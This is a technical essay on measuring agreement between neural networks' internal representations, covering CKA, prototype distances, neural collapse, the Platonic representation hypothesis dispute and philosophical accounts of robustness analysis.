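If all prototype distances were exactly equal, there would be no similarity ranking, and Pearson's r would be undefined because computing it would require dividing by zero. When the distances are nearly equal, the ranking depends on tiny differences. Suppose every distance in two networks lies between 9.9 and 10.1. The correlation is 1 if the small departures from 10 match and about 0 if they are unrelated. CKA between the prototypes would be close to 1 in both cases, even if someone shuffled the prototypes' names.

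Ordinary training often stops well short of collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for the tightening of categories in two image and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of it, even after more than three times the standard amount of training. Townsend's networks probably stopped early too, since their error on held-back photographs decided when training ended.

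Where collapse sets in, it matters whether the remaining differences still follow meaning, with dogs nearer to cats than to lorries. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this with small language models and invented languages. In the simplest language, each of eight labels stood for a combination of one of two colours and one of four shapes. The labels did not indicate that, for example, a red circle and a red square share a colour. Early in training, the models still arranged the inputs by the number of attributes they shared, and for some models the correlation with an ideal table of shared attributes was close to 1. By the end of 10,000 passes through the data, this order had weakened and the distances had become more equal.

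Zhao and colleagues also recomputed the correlation without same-label pairs, which rules out category separation as the source of the early order. Larger models generally showed a clearer order early on and a more complete collapse later. For a simplified model, the researchers prove that the first training step tends to favour shared attributes, while the best possible final solution has equal distances. How well a network's ranking follows meaning may therefore depend on when its training stopped.

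Image networks show a milder version of the same pattern. Malashin and colleagues compared how similar ImageNet categories are in a network with how similar they are in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds. The correlation rose steeply over the first five passes through the images, peaked at 0.6 around the middle of training and then began to fall. However, they measured how much the point clouds of two categories overlap, after a transformation that evens out their density, so the distances between prototypes may not decline in the same way.

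Small differences can carry information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs such as "airplane & dog". They trained a network on the merged labels until it had apparently collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, one for each original category. Yang and colleagues used these to recover the original ten categories with 93% accuracy on new pictures, and the smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data. This result concerns differences within a category, but a similarity ranking of categories depends on differences between them.

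There is less evidence on whether such differences repeat from one training run to another. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes five networks trained on handwritten digits from different random starts. All five crossed the threshold for collapse after 335 to 360 passes. Their prototypes later moved slightly away from equal spacing, by amounts that varied substantially between runs. The measure covers only the total departure from equal spacing, so it doesn't show whether the same digits moved closer together each time.

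The closest evidence of repetition comes from ordinary ImageNet networks. *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) built category trees from three networks of different designs. The trees were more like each other than like WordNet, and the average position of each category tended to reflect visual properties. Different networks can thus share an order that differs from WordNet's. Semantic order also depends on how semantic distance is measured. Across 35 image models in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), object recognition declined steadily with semantic distance taken from trained classifiers, but had a U-shaped relation to distance in WordNet.

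A direct test would train several networks from different random starts until they collapse, then measure how well the small remaining differences among prototype distances correlate across networks. None of these studies did that, so it is uncertain whether retraining a collapsed network would produce the same ranking.

### Different features, similar distances

Two networks can also agree on which items are similar while responding to different features. If the shiny objects in a test set happen to be round and the dull ones long, a network that responds to shine and one that responds to shape will produce similar distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) called this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* and built networks to demonstrate it.

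Researchers trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another on the same pictures with a single pixel added to each, in a position that gave away the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the normal network. The second network came to depend completely on the pixel, classifying marked pictures perfectly and unmarked ones at close to chance. Yet on marked pictures, its distances matched the normal network's about as well as another normal network's would have. The match was poor on unmarked pictures, and it was much weaker on marked pictures too when the pixel positions did not follow the normal network's distances.

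A further experiment addressed the possible objection that the researchers had copied the answer into the pictures. It used a simpler scheme, in which the pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, with faces and bodies in separate places. The distances in a network trained on these pictures matched recordings from human visual cortex as closely as the distances in a network trained on natural images did. When the pixels were placed at random, the match was significantly worse. Test sets often contain such broad groups, so any feature that varies with them, such as texture or colour, could have the same effect. Dujmović and colleagues note that their experiments do not show that this has happened in any existing study.

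Networks that differ only in their random start are less likely to have this problem. They learn from the same pictures and labels, so they are likely to pick up the same features, though these may be unintended, such as the lighting in a set of portraits. The risk is greater for systems that differ in design or training data. The remedy is to compare them on items in which the suspected features vary independently.

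### Scores that a few directions or items dominate

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. The principal components of a layer's activations are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A component's weight in CKA grows with the square of its variance. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 10 and twenty with variance 1. Deleting the twenty removes two thirds of the total variance, but CKA between the full and reduced activations is still √(100/120), or about 0.91.

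Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this weakness in BERT, a language model. They deleted components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and had to remove 97% of them before the change in CKA exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models with different random starts. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the activations to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch, detected the damage when about 85% of the components had been deleted.

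A single odd item can dominate a score as well. If two networks with ten hidden units each scatter a hundred items at random around a centre, their CKA will be about 0.1 and the correlation of their distances about 0. Moving the same item in both networks to ten times as far from the centre as the rest raises CKA to about 0.8 and the correlation of distances to about 0.94, although the other 99 items are as unrelated as before. The formula for category separation applies here too, because the odd item is in 2% of the pairs and makes all of them long. Spearman's coefficient rises only to about 0.06, because ranks do not reflect how much longer those distances are.

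Similarities in the inputs can also raise a score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image network. On twenty pictures, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the intact network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10. Pictures with similar pixels remain similar after passing through a layer of random weights, so both random networks preserved the same similarities among the pictures.

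To correct for this, Cui and colleagues estimated how much of each network's similarity table the input table could account for, subtracted it and compared what was left. The random networks then scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72. The correction worked best in early layers. In the last four of the network's eight blocks, even the corrected scores almost never distinguished pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. But the trained networks in that test had learned from different sets of pictures and may have had little in common in those layers.

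A comparable correction is possible for Townsend's colour networks. If q is the correlation between learned and raw prototype distances, removing the linear effect of the raw distances changes a correlation of r between networks to (r − q²)/(1 − q²). Applying this formula to Townsend's averages lowers them from 0.92–0.98 to 0.81–0.94.

Despite these weaknesses, later work has not found a score that is better than CKA everywhere. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared 24 scores on six tests, using networks that process images, language or graphs (sets of linked items). Some tests used groups of networks that ought to differ, for example because one group had learned correct labels and another random ones. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. A form of nearest-neighbour overlap did best for images. The Procrustes distance, which had performed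 consistently well for Ding and colleagues, was reliably in the top half but did not stand out.

Another ReSi test compared ten networks that differed only in their random start and checked whether pairs with more similar activations also made more similar predictions. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the correlation between activation similarity and prediction similarity was 0.30 using CKA and 0.12 using representational similarity analysis. None of the 24 correlations exceeded 0.45. A slightly higher similarity score for one pair of networks is therefore weak evidence that this pair behaves more alike.

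The benchmark also includes a test much like Dujmović's. Klabunde and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data that revealed the label with varying reliability, then compared the networks on items with random shortcuts. CKA and representational similarity analysis both separated the groups of image networks perfectly. For BERT they scored only 0.38 and 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Independent test items make hidden differences in features easier to find, but a given score may still not reflect them.

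### Choosing a comparison and reporting it

The choice of comparison depends on the question.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Do the networks separate the same categories? | Average distances within and between categories |
| Do they rank the categories alike? | Prototype distances |
| Do they agree beyond a broad split, such as animals and artefacts? | Prototype distances inside each broad group |
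| Do they agree about examples of the same category? | Within-category distances |
| Did training produce the agreement? | Trained and untrained networks, with and without a correction for input similarity |
| Do they respond to the same features? | Distances between items in which those features vary independently |

An all-points correlation mixes several of these questions, so a study that reports one should also give the prototype and within-category figures. It should state the number of categories, the number of examples in each, when training stopped, and the layer sizes, which can affect some scores. Reporting a rank correlation alongside Pearson's r helps show how much a wide gap or a few extreme distances affect the result. For prototypes, the spread of the distances relative to their average shows whether they differ enough for agreement on their ranking to matter. If the spread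 is only 1%, even a perfect correlation reflects differences that may not affect how the network sorts anything.

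## Agreement among large modern models

Townsend's networks had one hidden layer. Deep networks have many, each with its own activation space, so comparing two deep networks requires choosing which layers to compare. Kornblith and colleagues used this matching problem to test similarity scores. They trained ten image networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, changing only the random start. For each layer of one network, they then looked for the most similar layer of another. This should be the layer at the same depth. It was in 99.3% of cases when they used CKA, and in 1.4% to 45.4% of cases when they used the other scores they tried. Guessing among nine layers would be right 11% of the time.

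The test shows that separate training runs produce related layers. But matching layers can pass it without agreeing in detail, because they only have to be more alike than other layers. Just before the output, two networks agreed strongly in about ten directions, roughly one for each category. Much of the agreement at that depth may therefore come from both networks keeping the categories apart.

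### Agreement falls with depth

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured agreement layer by layer. They too trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and each classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly. They gave every network the same 1,000 images, 100 from each category, and computed the 499,500 pairwise distances in each layer. They then correlated these distances for all 45 pairs of networks, and repeated the experiment with two other designs. Their figures are squares of Pearson's r, so the table adds the approximate r.

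| Network design | Layer | Shared variance | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | Last | 44% | 0.67 |
| All-CNN-7 | Layer with least agreement | 71% | 0.84 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Layer with least agreement | 62% | 0.79 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Just before the output | 84% | 0.92 |

The first layers agreed closely in all three designs. Agreement then fell considerably with depth, though in AlexNet it partly recovered near the output. A new random start made about as much difference as training on a separate set of images of the same categories.

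The networks disagreed mostly about individual images rather than categories. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, distances between the ten category prototypes shared 88% of their variance between networks, compared with 44% for distances between individual images. By the rule of thumb from the first section, two networks would order about 11% of comparisons between pairs of categories differently, and about 27% of comparisons between pairs of images. Averaging alone does not explain the gap, because averages over random groups of images agreed significantly less than the category prototypes did.

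Some of the prototype agreement could still reflect only the split between CIFAR-10's six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. But for this split alone to produce the observed correlation of about 0.94, animal-vehicle pairs would have to be farther apart than pairs within the same group by nearly eight standard deviations.

Townsend's large CAFE networks showed the opposite pattern, so agreement at one level does not reliably predict agreement at the other. The result also depends on the choice of score. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA within single categories was similar to CKA over all images.

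### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues asked whether models with much less in common also agree. They compared image models with language models, which are trained on text.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They fed the captions to language models and the pictures to image models, which gave each picture-caption pair a point in every activation space. They then computed the nearest-neighbour overlap, with ten neighbours, for every combination of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models.

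*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that models agree because a picture and a caption are two records of the same world. According to the paper, few ways of arranging inputs serve many tasks at once, large models are better able to find them, and training favours simple solutions. Capable models should therefore converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever data they are trained on. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

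They supported this with an idealised case. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur together, and let K(x, x′) be the similarity it assigns to observations x and x′. In the ideal case,

K(x, x′) = t · log[P(x′ | x) / P(x′)] + constant

where P(x′) is how often x′ occurs overall, P(x′ | x) is how often it occurs together with x, and t is a fixed scale. If pictures and captions both recorded events completely, the frequencies would be the same in both, and so would the similarities and distances. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the condition holds only in part.

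The ideal case predicts agreement on all distances, but the evidence covered only the ten nearest neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its proponents specify what they are comparing and which differences between models to ignore. The 2026 dispute has been largely about these two choices.

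### Calibrating scores against shuffled data

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. With a fixed number of items, unrelated activations get a higher CKA the more directions they vary in. Averaged over all ways of shuffling the items of one model, CKA is exactly

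√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of items and P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of directions in the two layers. A layer that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in others has P = 10. For networks X and Y in the first section, P is 1 and 1.56 and n is 4, which gives the 0.42 found there by shuffling the names. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10 if both layers have an effective 100 directions and 0.39 if they have 400. For nearest-neighbour overlap it is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, whatever the width.

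The other reason is depth. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Gröger and colleagues showed this with models made of random numbers. The highest CKA was greater between models with 128 layers than between models with two, even though the models were unrelated.

To correct for width, they calibrate each score as follows:

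1. Compute the observed score for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the items in one model many times, as in a permutation test, and compute the score each time.
3. Put the observed score and all the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold.
4. If the observed score is at or below the threshold, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (observed − threshold)/(1 − threshold), so that a perfect match still scores 1.

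Suppose the observed CKA is 0.40 and the highest of 19 shuffled scores is 0.08. When all twenty scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the nineteenth is 0.08, so the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 0.35.

If a study reports the highest score over all combinations of layers, the shuffled data must go through the same selection. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to every layer of one model at once, score every combination of layers, and keep the highest score. They set the threshold from these highest shuffled scores.

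They applied the method to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same kind of picture-caption data and the same layer selection as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, another measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Video and text models showed a similar pattern, but the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap appeared only with the larger video models.

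A version of CKA that counts only very close items showed no agreement after calibration. So the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call their conclusion the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They present it as a narrower version of the Platonic hypothesis, because agreement on all distances would imply agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse.

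### When the threshold comes from another layer

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can itself remove a trend, because the highest observed score may come from a different combination of layers than the highest shuffled score. This matters for CKA, because its chance level differs between layers, but it hardly affects nearest-neighbour overlap.

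The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect. It compares two language models, one small and one large, with the same image model, and there are only two combinations of layers to try.

| Comparison | Observed CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, middle layers | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Small model, last layers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Large model, middle layers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
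| Large model, last layers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Small model, highest score | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Large model, highest score | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

In the middle layers, calibrated agreement rises with model size, from 0.35 to 0.44. But calibrating the highest score of any layer makes agreement fall with size, from 0.29 to 0.17, because the large model's highest score comes from its middle layers and is compared with a threshold set by its last layers, where chance agreement is high.

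Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 image models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the largest chance level of any layer, which the researchers could calculate from each model separately. The observed score grew faster than this threshold only in Pythia, which was also the only family where the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

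Their evidence also has gaps. They compared only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each combination of layers before selecting the highest score. Instead it reversed, to −0.88, so a threshold taken from another layer cannot be the whole explanation in that family.

Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling every item's vector to the same length. With clipping, the mid-depth trends for BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. In this family, even the neighbour trend depended on how the researchers treated a few extreme values.

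### Neighbours in larger collections

Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that overlap between language and image models collapses on much larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 4% of 256 pictures but the closest 0.06% of 16,384, so the models have to agree on much finer differences in the larger collection.

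On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the median overlap between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of pictures rose from 256 to 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from 2.3 times the chance level to 14 times.

The models must share some structure finer than broad topics, because their overlap fell by a factor of only about eleven when the collection became 64 times larger. If they agreed only on a few broad topics and their neighbours within each topic were random, the overlap would have fallen by a factor of about 64.

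For pairs of Pythia models with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that differed only in their random start, the overlap hardly changed with the size of the collection. For pairs of different image models, the overlap fell as the collection grew, but more slowly than for pairs of a language model and an image model.

### Who is near and how near

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the two changes, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores the size of distances.

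Another measure of agreement compares two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, so 1,024 items give 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that the two models have in common. It rose with model size much as nearest-neighbour overlap did, and all 204 model pairs scored significantly above chance on both measures.

They then made both scores depend on distance. Each shared link counts with a weight of

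exp(−|log(d/d′)| / τ)

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's own scale, and a smaller τ demands a closer match. The last two columns give the share of the original calibrated score that remains.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

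Some loss is inevitable, since a stricter standard can only lower the weights. The middle row is roughly what we would expect if shared links differed in length by a tenth. As with Churchland's index, lengths that are all nearly equal would match this well by accident. A more telling result is that the rise with model size also flattened as the standard became stricter, for both neighbours and the tree. You and colleagues conclude that models converge much more on which items are related, locally and globally, than on distances.

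The global half of this conclusion is weaker than the local half. The minimum spanning tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that language and image models shared, so the tree score largely repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which connect clusters of neighbours, matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but there was no clear evidence that this agreement grew with model size.

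Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why models might agree more on neighbours than on distances. In their account, each item has a few of a very large number of possible attributes, and a model's similarity between two items depends mainly on the attributes they share, which different models weight differently. Two pictures of brown dogs on beaches share so many attributes that they are close under almost any weighting, but whether a dog on a beach is closer to a cat on a sofa or to a boat at sea depends on the weights. They prove a version of this for models with little noise and nearly independent attributes.

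### Untrained language models

Calibration removes the agreement expected between unrelated activations, but not the agreement that two networks have before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured this untrained baseline for language models. They gave 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem and compared all 91 pairs of models. They then repeated the procedure with randomly weighted versions of the models.

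| Score | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 5 | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models agreed more than the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the agreement comes from the models' common architecture and that training makes models agree less. Mehrer and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image networks, where agreement between networks that started from different random weights fell as performance rose during training.

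The CKA values are not calibrated, so chance agreement between wide layers could have raised them. But chance cannot account for the neighbour overlap of 0.592, because the overlap expected by chance for five neighbours among 800 problems is only 0.006. The division into four kinds of problem cannot account for it either, since that would by itself produce an overlap of about 0.025. The untrained models must have shared fairly detailed similarities among the problems. The text itself is a likely source. Problems with many words in common, or of similar length, may stay close together when they pass through random weights, just as pictures with similar pixels did in the random image networks of Cui and colleagues.

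A CKA of 0.6 between trained models is therefore not, on its own, evidence that they learned the same thing. But their agreement is not necessarily left over from before training. Untrained models might agree on which problems use similar words, while trained models agree on which have similar meanings. The trained models' agreement could then be entirely learned and still produce a lower score. Testing this would require comparing trained models with untrained ones. Kornblith and colleagues did this for image networks and found that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained networks. Another option is to correct for similarities in the input, as Cui and colleagues did.

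The comparison is also uncertain because Usama and Chang do not state which layers the two averages cover, and agreement between their trained models varied greatly with depth. CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers, above the untrained average. It fell to 0.274 in the layers after the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model's answer would be correct. Training may therefore make models more similar at some depths and less similar at others.

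In the same experiment, the models agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. These results show that high agreement does not require correct answers, but they do not directly contradict Huh and colleagues' finding that agreement grows with ability, which came from comparing stronger and weaker models on the same items.

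### What this means for similarity rankings

A similarity ranking depends only on the order of distances, so two models could agree on it even if their distances differ. Shi and colleagues describe an ideal case of this, in which two models learn from the same patterns of co-occurrence but with different training objectives. With enough data, a squared distance D in the first model becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the second, where t is a positive constant. This compresses long distances but keeps their order, so the rankings match perfectly while CKA stays below 1. Even in this case, exact agreement took a lot of data. In simulations with eight test items, the order of all 28 distances matched in none of 96 pairs of models trained on up to 270 million examples, and in 94 of 96 pairs trained on 17 billion.

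Existing language and image models do not fit this ideal. Shi and colleagues tried to predict the squared distances in one model from those in the other, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never decreases. If the two models had put the distances in the same order and differed only in their sizes, the curve would have removed the mismatch that the line left. In the typical pair, it removed only about 0.1% of the total mismatch or less. The models therefore differ in the order of the distances as well as their size.

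Nearest-neighbour overlap is weak evidence of agreement on the rest of the ranking. Suppose two models have the same ten nearest neighbours for a picture among 1,023 others, but their orderings within those ten, and within the other 1,013, are independent. By the formula for separated groups in the previous section, the rank correlation between their full rankings is only 0.03. The surviving evidence for convergence therefore concerns the top of each item's ranking, and even there, real models agree on fewer than half of the items.

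Training details can determine whether models that differ only in their random start agree. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Under ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the study's standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however large the finite training set. With weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, agreement was reliable with 4,096 or more training examples. Weight decay removes the network's freedom to stretch its hidden layer and undo the stretching in the output layer.

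The 2026 dispute is about single pictures and captions, whereas Townsend's rankings were of categories. Mehrer and colleagues found that networks agreed far better on category prototypes than on single images, so language and image models might agree much more about categories than about individual items. To test this directly, researchers would choose the layers in advance, compute prototypes for many categories in each model, and compare the resulting similarity rankings, with untrained versions of the same models as a baseline.

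## What agreement between networks is evidence for

Townsend's twenty large networks trained on the CAFE faces can serve as the test case. The argument from their agreement has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The networks started from different random weights.
2. Their prototype distances still correlate highly.
3. Such agreement would be unlikely if the arrangement of prototypes were an accident of one run.
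4. So something that the runs share produces it.

The argument supports a narrow conclusion, that another network with 80 hidden units, trained in the same way on the same photographs, would probably rank the ten people in a similar order. It supports "robust internal structure" only if "robust" means stable under the changes actually made, which here were mainly to the starting weights. It doesn't establish anything about networks of another design, other photographs, or whether the people look alike.

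Within those limits the evidence is good, because the software draws the starting weights at random. The twenty networks are therefore a random sample of what this training recipe produces, and ordinary statistics apply. If all twenty placed the same two people closest together, we could be 95% confident that at least 86% of networks trained by the recipe would do the same, because 0.86 to the power of twenty is about 0.05.

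### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but the runs are only partly independent. They share the photographs, the names, the number of layers, the way the outputs encode a person, the error measure and the rule for adjusting weights. The software even draws their starting weights from the same distribution. Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations*, imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. The extra copies could reveal a misprint in the first one, but not a reporter's mistake. Likewise, retraining from new random weights reveals the peculiarities of a single run but does not test anything the runs have in common.

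The second premise holds for the large face networks but fails for the small ones, so for those the argument cannot start.

The small networks do help with the third premise, which requires some idea of what an accident would look like. They show that a network can name people correctly without adopting a common ranking, in which case the correlation is near 0 rather than near 0.8. The premise is weaker for scores with a high chance level, such as CKA on few items. It also does not establish whether the structure was learned, because untrained networks can agree too.

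The "something that the runs share" could be many things, but it can't be the names alone, because their target outputs are all equally far apart. The random starting weights don't favour any ranking either, on average. The ranking must come from the photographs and their grouping by person, as this design and training method process them. The photographs capture the shapes of the faces, but also haircuts, lighting and distance from the camera.

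### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the agreement has three possible explanations. The networks may rank people by lasting differences between their faces ("real structure"), each network's ranking may depend on its starting weights ("accident"), or the networks may rank people by how the photographer lit them ("artefact").

Suppose that real structure and accident are equally likely at first, and that high agreement has a probability of 0.9 under real structure and 0.05 under accident. By Bayes' rule, observing high agreement raises the probability of real structure from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. If the alternative is instead an equally likely artefact, under which high agreement has a probability of 0.8, the same observation raises the probability of real structure only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. The increase is small because high agreement is almost as likely under the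 artefact as under real structure.

The next table starts with all three explanations equally likely. It adds a second test, in which someone trains new networks on new photographs of the same people under different lighting and compares these networks' prototypes with the old ones.

| Explanation | Probability of agreement between runs | After observing it | Probability of agreement with new photographs | After observing both |
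|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real structure | 0.9 | 51% | 0.8 | 90% |
| Artefact of lighting | 0.8 | 46% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Accident of starting weights | 0.05 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

After the first observation, the probability that the ranking is not an accident is 97%. This narrow conclusion is therefore secure while faces and lighting are still almost equally likely explanations.

Training twenty more networks on the old photographs would not settle whether real structure or lighting explains the agreement. Once a few runs have agreed, we would expect the next run to agree under either explanation, so seeing it agree barely changes the odds between the two.

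### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have debated this kind of inference since the biologist Richard Levins defended it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins argued that every model simplifies, so one can't tell from a single model whether a result reflects nature or the simplification. He concluded that if several models with different simplifications reach the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any of those simplifications.

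Agreement between networks is stronger evidence when the networks are independent. William Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), extended the idea of robustness to measurement and perception and warned that robustness can be an illusion. He discussed a set of mathematical models in which natural selection between groups looked ineffective. The biologist Michael Wade had found that these models agreed partly because they shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection.

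Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober took the objection further in a 1993 critique of Levins's paper. They argued that if we know one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them may be false, their agreement may only reflect an assumption they share, and it is unclear why it should count as evidence about the world. Levins replied that the models share a core that biologists have separate reasons to believe, and that varying the rest shows which results depend on the core.

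Michael Weisberg made this reply more precise in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). On his account, the analysis yields a conditional statement: if a certain core structure is present and nothing interferes, a certain result follows. In many models of predators and prey, for instance, a poison that kills both increases the prey's share of the population. Finding out whether a real population has the core structure requires observation.

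For neural networks, the conditional would be that if networks have this design and are trained in this way on these photographs, they arrive at roughly this ranking. Orzack and Sober's objection has little force here, because the claim is about the networks themselves and not about something they represent. The objection applies fully to the further inference that the seventh and tenth people really look alike.

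That further step has a close parallel in climate science. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker asked whether, when models agree on a prediction, we can conclude that it is likely to be true, be more confident in it, or claim more securely to have evidence for it. She argued that agreement among the climate models of the time did not, in general, justify any of these by itself. The first also requires a reason to think that at least one of the models is likely to be right about the prediction. The second requires that the models be more likely to agree on the prediction if it is true than if it is false, and shared errors undermine that.

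Elisabeth Lloyd replied in *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015) that climate models share a causal core, the warming effect of greenhouse gases, as well as errors, and that physics and observation separately support this core. Her reply works for climate models because of that separate support. Townsend's networks have no equivalent, since nobody has identified which features of the faces produce the ranking. The networks do have an advantage over climate models, because random starting weights provide a true random sample, while modelling centres don't choose their models at random.

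Jonah Schupbach's account in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) is probably the most useful here, because it does not require complete independence. A new result adds support if it could have distinguished the favoured explanation from a rival that also fits the earlier results. Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that the particles were alive. More pollen would not have tested that explanation, but powdered rock did, and its particles jiggled too.

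### Which change tests which rival

By Schupbach's standard, each change to the training tests a different rival, and several of the tests have at least partial results.

| What changes | Rival explanation it tests | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Accident of one run | Large face networks agree |
| Hidden-layer size | Something peculiar to one size | Colour networks agree, small face networks do not |
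| Architecture | A bias built into the design | Different image networks share broad groups of categories |
| Input encoding | Similarities created by the number format | Colour networks agree, but most of the encodings were alike |
| Dataset | Lighting, camera or choice of examples | New images changed CIFAR-10 networks about as much as new starting weights did |
| Training objective | The particular goal of training | Colour networks with different tasks agree far less |

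It is best to make these changes one at a time. If agreement survives several changes at once, it has passed several tests, but if it disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

When networks stop agreeing, the structure they shared may belong to the task rather than being an accident. Shi and colleagues trained image networks, each with one of two objectives that teach a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture. With 500,000 training images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives failed the study's standard for agreement on neighbours. A possible reason, according to Bangachev and colleagues, is that different objectives make different attributes important.

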